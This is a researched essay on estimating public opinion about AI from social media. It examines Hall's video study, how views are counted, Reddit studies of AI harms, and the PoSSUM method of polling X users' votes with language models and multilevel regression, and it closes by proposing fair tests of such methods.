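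The main obstacle is sample size. In a survey of 10,000 adults, about 1,800 would use X. If half of them shared their accounts, and 1% of all adults posted about AI on X, the linked sample would include only about 50 people who post about AI. The margin of error for their views would be about 14 points either way. That sample would be large enough to detect the 25-point gap in the earlier invented example, but not a 5-point gap.

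## 25,000 videos about AI in 2026 and the opposite answer from polls

Most of the studies so far used written posts or news articles. In 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall and his research group studied videos and published the results as *Memes > Doom* in Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. They found that on YouTube and TikTok, content that embraces AI exceeds content that opposes it by about 3 to 1.

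The researchers searched for keywords related to positive or negative sentiment about AI and collected about 25,000 videos from 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. They transcribed the videos with speech recognition software. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then selected the videos that were relevant and took a side, rechecked them under a stricter standard, and assigned them to topics from a fixed list. The researchers checked samples by hand to calibrate the models. They weighted each topic by its reach, the number of times people viewed or played its videos.

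After watching many of the videos themselves, Hall's group called the two sides "adopters" and "resisters" because "positive" and "negative" didn't quite fit.

| Adopting content | Share | Resisting content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job displacement | 13% |
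| Education and learning | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Breakthrough science | 1% | Energy and data centers | 6% |

The memes include AI-generated pandas dancing. In one of the career and productivity videos, the creator uses ChatGPT to plan a way out of debt. Artists and their supporters are the largest group resisting AI, and they use hashtags such as #noAI and coordinate requests to take down AI content. Many of the most popular videos about existential risk just show famous experts, such as Nobel winner Geoffrey Hinton, giving their opinions.

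A ratio of 3 positive to 1 negative is +50 on the net sentiment scale. Pew's June 2026 survey, in which 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned and 52% were more concerned than excited, scores −70. The 120-point gap is almost the same as the one in 2023 between posts about GPT-4 and Pew's poll.

Hall's group acknowledges that social media overrepresents people who are constantly online, calls sentiment "a crude object", and states that the 3 to 1 ratio doesn't mean people feel positive about AI in general. The group is less careful about nationality, describing the videos as what Americans encounter without mentioning any limit to American creators or viewers, though both platforms have users worldwide.

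### What the 3 to 1 consists of

Memes and effects make up 43% of the adopting side. Without them, the ratio falls from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (3 × 0.57), and net sentiment falls from +50 to +26. If we also remove the creative tools category, which includes an AI edit of *Game of Thrones*, the ratio is about 1.3 to 1 and net sentiment is +12. More than three quarters of the original score therefore depends on counting people who show off AI-generated entertainment as pro-AI.

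Existential risk makes up 8% of resisting content, which is a quarter of all classified content, so its share of the total is about 2%. Memes and effects make up about 32%. Both figures assume that the 3 to 1 ratio of adopting to resisting content is based on views, as the topic shares are. Hall's group also writes that adopting videos "outnumber" resisting ones, so the ratio may be based on the number of videos instead. In that case, the figures would be different if memes get more views per video than other content.

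The choice of keywords also affects the ratio. If the positive keywords bring in 15,000 relevant videos and the negative ones 5,000, the ratio is about 3 to 1 before a language model processes any of them. Adding "AI dance" to the list would raise the ratio, and adding "AI slop", a common insult for low-quality AI content, would probably lower it. Free Systems doesn't list the keywords. Hall's group could test how much they matter by repeating the analysis many times with a random half of the keywords from each side. If the ratio stayed between 2.5 and 3.5, the choice of keywords would be a minor problem.

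Adopters and resisters are also counted by different standards. A creator who posts an AI-generated panda counts as an adopter without expressing any opinion, but a creator who films a real panda doesn't count as a resister, because resisters have to object to AI. The ratio therefore compares people who use AI on camera with people who campaign or complain against it, and leaves out everyone who just doesn't use it. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 51% did not, a ratio of about 1 to 1.

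AI also makes the adopting side's videos cheap to produce. Someone with a video generator can post ten clips in a day, while opponents of AI art paid artists to make one of the resisting videos, an animation. A reader replying to the article suggested that the ratio might measure what creators have an incentive to produce instead of what the public feels.

### What a view counts

Weighting videos by reach is meant to keep mass-produced clips from distorting the result, since clips that nobody watches get no weight. Unlike counting posts, it also includes people who watch videos but never make any, although a view is weak evidence of what the viewer thinks.

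Since March 31, 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time one of its short videos starts or replays, with no minimum watch time. A person who sees an AI panda and immediately swipes it away adds one view to the adopting side. Tubefilter (2025), a news site about online video, reported that the change made YouTube's counting match that of Instagram and TikTok, although TikTok has been less open about its method. YouTube still shows creators a stricter count, "engaged views", which covers only people who chose to keep watching. Weighting by engaged views would be better, but outside researchers usually can't see them.

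Viewers also choose only some of what appears on their screens. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) examined viewing histories that TikTok users had given to researchers. Only about 10% of the videos a typical participant viewed came from accounts they followed, and that share stayed stable even as people followed more accounts. TikTok's recommendation system probably picked most of the rest. The system learns from what people watch, so its choices partly reflect their interests. But it may also keep showing AI clips to someone who watches them in disgust, and view counts don't distinguish those views from any others.

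A small number of operators can attract a very large number of views. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels that published AI-generated political videos, some about events that never happened. The network drew almost as many views as all 25,000 videos in Hall's study. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated content and together had more than 4.5 billion views. Neither total measures enthusiasm for AI, since many viewers may not have known that the videos were AI-generated.

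Campaigners can also pay for views. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. If existential risk accounts for 2% of the 2 billion views in Hall's study, it got about 40 million. Ten more sponsored episodes as popular as SciShow's would increase that total by almost half, even if no viewer changed their mind.

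Similar posts can also differ greatly in reach. Fortune (2026) compared three AI safety researchers' resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, although Fortune considered it nearly identical to Leike's. Coxon's post alone had more than twice as many views as all the existential risk videos in Hall's sample, though X may count views differently.

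Coxon's post came seven months after Sharma's and had about a hundred times the reach. Public concern can't have grown that much, because a majority of Americans were already worried about AI. Coxon's post may well have made many people more worried, but the number of views doesn't show how many.

### Using AI, showing it and approving of it

The gap between +50 and −70 doesn't require the people in the videos to be unusual. Gottfried and colleagues asked the same 5,119 adults about the effects of chatbots on their own lives and about the effects of AI on society:

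| Question, February 2026 | Positive | Negative | Net sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' effect on your productivity | 30% | 5% | +71 |
| Chatbots' effect on your creativity | 21% | 11% | +31 |
| AI's effect on you personally over 20 years | 23% | 31% | −15 |
| AI's effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | −43 |

Within one well-drawn sample, net sentiment ranges from +71 to −43 depending on the question. This is partly because the first two rows include only chatbot users. But many of these users must have answered positively about themselves and not about society. Of all respondents, 49% use chatbots and only 16% expected AI to be good for society, so even if everyone in that 16% used chatbots, at least two thirds of chatbot users didn't expect a positive effect on society.

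Videos about AI and productivity answer something like the first question, and Pew's question about concern and excitement is closer to the last, so both results can be correct.

Even frequent users are not especially optimistic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in the summer of 2026 that adults who had used AI many times in the past month were as likely to expect a positive impact on the country as a negative one (29% each). Among people who hadn't used it at all, 9% expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. But frequent users were about as likely as nonusers to expect a negative impact on jobs (57% and 58%).

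Showing AI content is also different from using AI. Emily Thorson, a political scientist at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, points out that people who open a video app purely for entertainment judge a clip by whether it entertains them. A viewer can laugh at dancing pandas without forming any view of the technology, and the clip's maker may mainly want an audience.

People also approve of uses of AI that they have no reason to make videos about. Annenberg asked about AI's impact in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). In the videos, breakthrough science makes up only 1% of adopting content. Anyone using the videos to learn what Americans like about AI would have missed the use they were most positive about.

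### Does behavior reveal more than answers?

A defender of the video study could reply that what people do is better evidence than what they tell a pollster. Complaining to a pollster takes little effort, and complaining about technology may be fashionable. Someone who says AI is harmful but spends every evening making AI videos may not really mind it.

This argument works if we want to know whether people find AI useful or fun enough to spend time on, because their behavior is the best evidence of that. But a decision to use AI shows only that the person expects to be better off using it, given that it already exists. One person who stops using ChatGPT won't save anyone's job or measurably reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A terrified person therefore has almost as much reason to use it as a relaxed one, just as someone who worries about climate change may still drive to work. Fear can even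 increase use, because workers who expect AI to make it harder to find a job have a good reason to learn how to use it, and their videos would count as adoption.

Hall has made a stronger version of the argument about politics. In a May 2026 post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), he noted that AI ranked only 29th among the issues Americans considered important. He also argued that Americans had been negative about social media for ten years without meaningful political action. He expected a real backlash only if unemployment rose by around two percentage points and people blamed AI.

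This is a good reason not to infer political action from a negative poll answer. But low salience doesn't make the answer insincere. Hall's own comparison also shows that use is poor evidence of approval, since Americans kept using social media throughout those ten years. Voting, donating or turning up to oppose a data center would reveal concern about AI more directly than making a meme, which reveals very little either way.

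### Do videos predict the polls?

Hall's group also argues that the videos matter even if they don't match current opinion. They write that social media is where ordinary people encounter AI on their own terms and "begin to form the views that eventually manifest in polls". Because opinion about AI is still forming, they call this content a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the thing it predicts.

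The idea is plausible, since people who know AI mostly through funny clips and job-hunting tips might come to like it. But the study covers a single period, and testing a leading indicator requires repeated measurements to compare with later polls. Hall's group also doesn't say how far ahead of the polls the videos are supposed to be, so no poll could clearly contradict the claim.

The available polls don't suggest that approval is growing. Young adults have probably seen more of these videos than anyone else, and their views have worsened the fastest. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 19% to 11%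 between 2024 and 2026. These surveys took place before or soon after the study came out, so approval could still rise later. But AI videos were popular before 2026, and there is no sign yet that they have made young people more favorable toward AI.

The topics of the videos may not be a better guide to the future than the ratio. Creative theft was a more common topic in the resisting videos (22%) than data centers (6%), yet opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys between the spring and summer of 2026. Worry about art may have grown as well, but Annenberg asked about the creative arts only in the spring, when 43% expected a negative impact.

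Existential risk was also a minor topic in the videos. Then, in early September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. There was little sign of this in the videos, but the panic followed one resignation post, so perhaps nothing could have predicted it.

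### Finding harms that experts left out

Posts and videos are much better at showing what kinds of concern exist than how common they are. A survey about AI risks would probably not offer "AI is demonic" as an answer, but Hall's group found TikTok videos that made this claim. They also noticed that TikTok videos about job losses often focused on manual and service jobs, while AI companies had been warning about office jobs. One video is enough to show that a concern exists, so a biased sample matters less here than when estimating a percentage.

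*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a language model to identify about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or distress about it. The model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, such as "API token leaks", merged similar ones in batches of 200, and organized the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing list of AI risks so that the categories would come from the posts. The computing cost about $3,500.

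Rowe and colleagues compared the result with the 24 types of risk in a list that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had compiled from expert sources. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 and partly covered another 8. They also included several harms that the MIT list lacked:

- the extra work that employees face when managers adopt AI tools too early
- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that set their pay
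- companies using customers' data to train AI without proper consent
- grief when a company discontinues or changes an AI companion.

Posts about grief jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model permanently. The reaction showed up within days, far sooner than it would have in an annual survey or a revised list of risks.

When the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had labeled as describing harm, only about 35 of them did. That would be a serious problem for estimating how common harm is. The model is still suited to discovery, because it missed very few relevant posts and people can discard the false alarms later.

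Rowe and colleagues say that their findings don't represent wider public concern. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of posts about AI harm. The 10% of collected posts that described harm therefore can't be used to estimate how many people AI has harmed.

The same applies to the share of posts about any particular danger. About 7% of the harm posts were filed under anxiety and existential distress, a subcategory that mixes fear of extinction with fear of losing a career. Hypothetical dangers counted only if the writer was clearly distressed, so a calm argument that AI could kill everyone would not have qualified. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) covered only two Reddit forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction.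 Of the 1,185 posts it broke down by theme, 12% were about existential risk and related dangers. That share would almost certainly have been higher without the addiction forum. These figures and the 2% from Hall's videos show how strongly the choice of source affects the share.

A concern can also be widespread even if few posts mention it. Environmental harm is on the MIT list, but so few of the Reddit posts mentioned it that it didn't get a category. Rowe and colleagues suggest this is because people on Reddit mostly write about their own everyday experiences. Yet in Annenberg's summer survey, 48% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on the environment.

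Surveys can then help show how many people a newly discovered harm might affect. About 8,500 of the Reddit posts were about grief over an AI companion, enough to establish that the experience is real and that companies should plan for it. In Pew's February survey, 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support. Such grief was therefore probably uncommon among adults overall, but a pollster would have to ask chatbot users directly to find out how many had felt it.

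## Correcting for who posts: estimating opinion from X accounts with language models

If the people who post are unrepresentative, researchers can try to correct for that. One of the most thorough attempts is PoSSUM (Cerina, 2025), a method for polling X users without asking them anything. Cerina used it to estimate support for the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, and comparing the estimates with the official result later showed how well the correction had worked.

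### How PoSSUM works

1. Build a pool of users. Cerina searched X for posts from the past week that mentioned the candidates. People who post about politics pay unusual attention to it, so he gave equal weight to searches for randomly chosen trending topics, which are often about sports or celebrities.
2. Remove unsuitable accounts. He dropped users who gave no location and users he had polled recently. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then judged whether each account belonged to a real person living in the United States.
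3. Fill quotas. The language model guessed each user's sex, age, household income, ethnicity and 2020 vote. Cerina kept the user only if the poll still needed someone with that combination. One set of quotas, for a poll of 1,500, called for six white women aged 45 to 54 with household incomes of $75,000 to $100,000 who had voted for Joe Biden.
4. Collect more text. Cerina downloaded the last 20 posts of users he had found through political searches. He took twice as many from the other users, whose posts reveal less about their politics.
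5. Infer each person's answers. The language model read the user's name, description, profile picture and posts, and picked the most likely answer to each question, including how the person would vote in 2024. It had to pick one even if the profile contained no clue, and to rate from 0 to 100 how speculative the choice was.
6. Extrapolate to the population, using a technique called multilevel regression and post-stratification.

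Ordinary post-stratification would fail here because the groups are too small. Cerina divided the population by sex, age, income, ethnicity, past vote and state, which makes about 97,000 combinations, but each poll had only about 1,000 people. The multilevel regression instead estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the chance of voting for each candidate. If a category contains few people, the regression pulls its estimate toward those of similar categories, such as neighboring states. Cerina could then predict the vote for every combination, including those with nobody in the sample.

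The last step is a weighted average:

state estimate = sum of (people in each group × predicted share in that group) ÷ people in the state

If a state has one group of 600,000 people with 30% support for a candidate and another of 400,000 with 80% support, the estimate is (180,000 + 320,000) ÷ 1,000,000, or 50%. The group sizes come mainly from the Census Bureau. The census doesn't record votes, so Cerina estimated how each group had voted in 2020 from a survey of 60,000 people. PoSSUM therefore replaces the interviews in a poll but still needs a large survey to estimate past votes.

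### What it got right in 2024

Cerina ran five polls between August and October 2024 and published them during the campaign. The last one, of about 1,050 users, gave Donald Trump a 65% chance of winning. It correctly predicted the winner in Washington, D.C., and every state except Nevada.

The estimated margins between Trump and Kamala Harris were less accurate. They were typically off by 7.3 points, mainly because the method made lopsided states look too close. In the seven swing states they were off by about 3 points. Only 61% of state results fell inside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. On average the estimates were 2.6 points too low for Trump, although many people think of X as right-leaning.

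PoSSUM interviews nobody, but its errors were similar in size to those of conventional pollsters. Its typical error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 0.5 points smaller than the New York Times/Siena College poll's, but 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. Each comparison covers only the states that both PoSSUM and the other pollster had polled.

It is less clear how much of the accuracy came from the posts. Cerina used the 2020 vote to set the quotas, predict each person's choice and weight the groups, and he also gave the regression each state's 2020 results. Only six states changed sides between the two elections, so predicting the same winners as in 2020 would have been right for 45 out of 51. PoSSUM also estimated a national swing of 2.5 points toward Trump. Adding that to his 2020 margin in every state would have picked 50 winners, missing Michigan instead of Nevada, which PoSSUM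 missed. PoSSUM therefore needed little new information beyond the national swing to call the states, and its estimate of that swing was less than half of the true 5.9 points, though closer than YouGov's 1.9.

*Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025), an earlier study that applied a related method to tweets from the 2020 campaign, leads to a similar conclusion. Its best estimates of the gap between the parties in each state were typically off by 6 points. Adding the national swing to each state's 2016 result would have cut the typical error to 3 points, although nobody knew the exact swing before the election.

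The posts may have revealed more about some groups than others. PoSSUM estimated that Black voters had moved 8.7 points toward Trump since 2020, close to the 8.4 points in other polls. But its estimate for Hispanic voters was only 1.1 points, against 18.9 in other polls. Cerina suspects that the language model relied on stereotypes and labeled some Hispanic Trump supporters as white.

Cerina could not have adjusted the published polls to fit the result, so they are a much better test than a correlation found afterward. In *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, which came out before the vote, Cerina and Duch reported a September estimate of 301 electoral votes for Trump, who won 312. The 2025 version of the regression has an extra term, absent from the earlier article, that lets the effect of a person's past vote depend on how their state voted. Fixing the whole model before the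 first poll would have made the test stricter.

### Twitter polls in 2016 and 2020

A much cruder source, polls that Twitter users posted for anyone to answer, also gave good results after correction. For *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,753 of these polls, which asked questions such as "Who has your vote?" and drew about a million votes. People picked an answer themselves, so software didn't have to infer their opinions from their words.

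The uncorrected results were badly wrong. Half of the 2020 polls had Trump at 60% or more against Biden, who won the election. The 15% of polls with the most votes were even further off, with a median of 86% for Trump.

The votes are anonymous, so the researchers treated the people who retweeted or liked each poll as stand-ins for the voters. They used software to infer these people's sex, age, politics and location, and fitted a regression of this form:

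Trump's share in a poll = a + b × share of men + c × share aged 40 or over + d × share on the right + ...

For 2020, replacing an entirely left-leaning group of stand-ins with an entirely right-leaning one would raise Trump's predicted share by 53 points. To estimate each election's result, the researchers put the actual electorate's makeup into the same equation. The estimates were off by 0.9 points for 2016 and 1.9 points for 2020.

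Scarano and colleagues used information that nobody had before the vote, although they didn't fit the regression to the election results. They took the makeup of the electorate from exit polls of the same two elections. Pollsters adjust their final exit polls to match the official count, so part of the outcome probably entered the correction. The researchers also worked in 2023, when they could see how close each version of the method came to the results. But they tried many cutoffs for how many votes a poll needed to be included, and the error mostly stayed between 1 and 4 points. Weighting the 2020 polls with the 2016 exit poll, which was available in time, would have been a fairer test.

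The corrected estimates were also much worse for individual groups, such as men or people under 30, with an average error of 8 to 10 points. Some of this error may come from defining the groups differently from the exit polls. But it also suggests that the national figure was so accurate partly because errors in different groups canceled out, which they might not do for another question.

### When reweighting works

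Suppose that half of 1,000 adults are under 45, and that 40% of the younger half and 60% of the older half are worried about AI. The true share of worried adults is then 50%. Younger people post much more, so a sample of posts will overrepresent them.

| | Under 45 | 45 and over | All posters | After reweighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, among all adults | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | | |
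| Worried, if posters are typical of their age group | 40 of 100 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 52 of 120 (43%) | 50% |
| Worried, if worried people post three times as often | 60 of 90 (67%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 78 of 112 (70%) | 74% |

When posters are typical of their age group, the only problem is that there are too few older ones. Weighting the two age groups equally gives (40% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 50%, which is the correct figure.

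When worried people of every age post three times as often as unworried people, reweighting by age makes the estimate worse. It rises from 70% to 74% because older posters, 82% of whom are worried, gain weight. A multilevel regression would have the same problem, since it would use the posters to estimate that about 82% of all older people are worried.

An analyst who knew that worried people post three times as often as unworried people could easily correct the error. Among the younger posters, 60 are worried and 30 are not, so the odds are 2 to 1. Dividing by three gives odds of 2 to 3, or 40%, which is the true share of younger people who are worried. The same calculation for the older posters gives 60%.

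Cerina and Duch used a correction of this kind in their study of the 2020 election. In simulations where people's choice of candidate affected whether they were in the sample, the usual method's average bias was about 9 points higher than with random samples. The correction reduced this difference to 1.5 points. But to calculate how over-represented each candidate's supporters are, the analyst has to know the candidate's support in the whole population. Cerina and Duch took this from FiveThirtyEight's national forecasts, which rely on ordinary polls.

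For AI, this means an analyst would already need to know how many people are worried, which is the figure the correction is meant to estimate. The correction might still be useful if a national survey supplied the overall figure and posts were used only to estimate how worry differs between states that are too small for the survey to cover well. This would require worried people to be over-represented among posters by about the same factor in every state.

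### Why votes are easier than worry

PoSSUM does not include that correction, yet its error was moderate, probably because people's past votes strongly predict their next vote. Suppose 95% of people who voted for Trump in 2020 plan to do so again, and these loyal voters are three times as likely to post as the others. Then about 98% of the posters in this group will be loyal, an error of only 3 points, because there are so few disloyal voters to miss.

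No trait that analysts can easily infer strongly predicts concern about AI. Political leaning, for example, predicts it only weakly, so weighting by politics would leave most of the error in place if worried people on both sides posted more than others.

The link between politics and votes also helped the Twitter polls, because the politics of the people who shared a poll predicted its result well. Knowing their politics would help much less in predicting the result of a Twitter poll that asked "Are you worried about AI?"

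### People who never mention AI

Most X accounts probably never mention AI, so an analyst has two bad options. The first is to keep only the users who express a view on AI, but they chose to post about it and may be more worried or more enthusiastic than everyone else. The second is to include users regardless of what they post about, as Cerina did with his trending topics, and use the language model to guess the views of those who don't mention AI.

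The second option reduces topic self-selection. But if a profile belongs to a nurse in Ohio who posts about her dogs, the model can only estimate how worried such a person usually is, which it may have learned from polls in its training data. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* objects to simulated respondents on these grounds, since a poll's main purpose is to gather new data and a simulation gathers none. PoSSUM is a partial exception because it reads new posts by real people, but the objection still largely applies to people who never post about AI.

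Suppose a sample has 1,000 accounts, and 50 of them mention AI. Old polls put concern at 50%, so the model's guesses for the other 950 average 50%. If true concern then jumps to 70%, and the 50 accounts that mention AI fully reflect this, the estimate will be 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 50%, or 51%. The method will miss nearly all of the change. If concern had stayed at 50%, the same method would have matched a new survey almost exactly and looked accurate.

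Something like this may have happened in 2024, when PoSSUM overestimated support for the independent candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points. One explanation Cerina offers is that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, when Kennedy was polling much better. PoSSUM also did not clearly follow changes during the campaign, though five small polls were too few to settle whether it could. A model trained before September 2026 would likewise have no information about that month's warnings about AI, except what people's posts said about them.

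Cerina found that the language model's guesses can be useful. Of the 4,982 responses in his five polls, 2,814 contained at least one trait that the model had rated as highly speculative. When he left these responses out, the state estimates became much less accurate, partly because the last poll shrank to 377 people. But he argues that the guesses must also have contained real information, since pure noise would not have improved the estimates.

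That is plausible for elections, because much published data connects people's traits with their votes. It is less likely to hold for AI, where the surveys are recent and opinions are changing. Even success on one political question doesn't guarantee success on another. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the survey company Verasight gave its simulated respondents more information about real voters and used a newer language model. Predictions of the midterm vote improved, but predictions of Trump's approval rating got worse. Verasight has a commercial interest in human respondents, but the mixed result is a good reason to test each question separately.

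The guesses about users' traits can also be wrong. Cerina and Duch compared labels from an older model, GPT-3.5, with those of human workers who saw much the same profiles. The model's labels would have put about 590 more people out of every 1,000 in the highest income bracket than the workers' labels would have. Nobody knew the users' real incomes, so the workers may have been wrong too, but two sets of labels that differ this much will lead to very different weights. Current models are much better at reading a profile, but they still can't determine a user's income or opinion if the profile contains no evidence of it.

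A more modest approach is to use language models only for the questions they can answer well. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that models predict poll answers more accurately for some questions and groups than for others, and that these differences are predictable. It proposes interviewing people mainly where the model is likely to do poorly. Concern about AI after a month of alarming news would be a good topic for interviews.

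### A fair test

No election shows how many people are worried about AI, so the closest substitute is a probability survey of the same population, using the same question in the same weeks. Researchers would publish their estimate from X before the survey results came out, along with their search terms, the exact model and instructions, and their weights. Like Cerina, they would use a language model whose training ended well before the survey. With 1,000 accounts and a survey of 1,300 people, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 percentage points, so a smaller gap would not count against the method.

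When testing a method against a survey, the choice of survey question matters as much as the size of the error. Pew's main measure of concern has barely changed since 2023, so a method could probably match Pew's next result by repeating the last one.

Questions whose answers change over time are more useful for testing a method. Annenberg's panel, for example, became more opposed to local data centers in 2026 while its view of AI in general hardly changed, and Pew found that concern was rising among young adults but falling among those aged 50 to 64. Reproducing these differences from posts, using a model that had not been exposed to the surveys, would be strong evidence in a method's favor.

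Researchers should also check whether the posts contribute anything. They could rerun the method, giving the language model only each user's age, sex, state and politics. They could also swap posts between users who share those traits, so that the model reads one 30-year-old Texan's posts when it guesses another's opinion. The swap should leave the national estimate about the same but make the guesses about individuals worse. If those guesses don't get worse, the model is relying on demographic stereotypes rather than on what each user wrote.

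Checking a language model's guesses about individuals requires people who have both answered a survey and shared their X accounts, and Cerina recommends matching survey answers to accounts. The most informative test would be on people who have never posted about AI. If 52% of them said in the survey that they were worried, guessing "worried" every time would be right 52% of the time. If a language model isn't right more often than that, reading their posts hasn't improved its guesses, and running it on a million more accounts like theirs wouldn't help.
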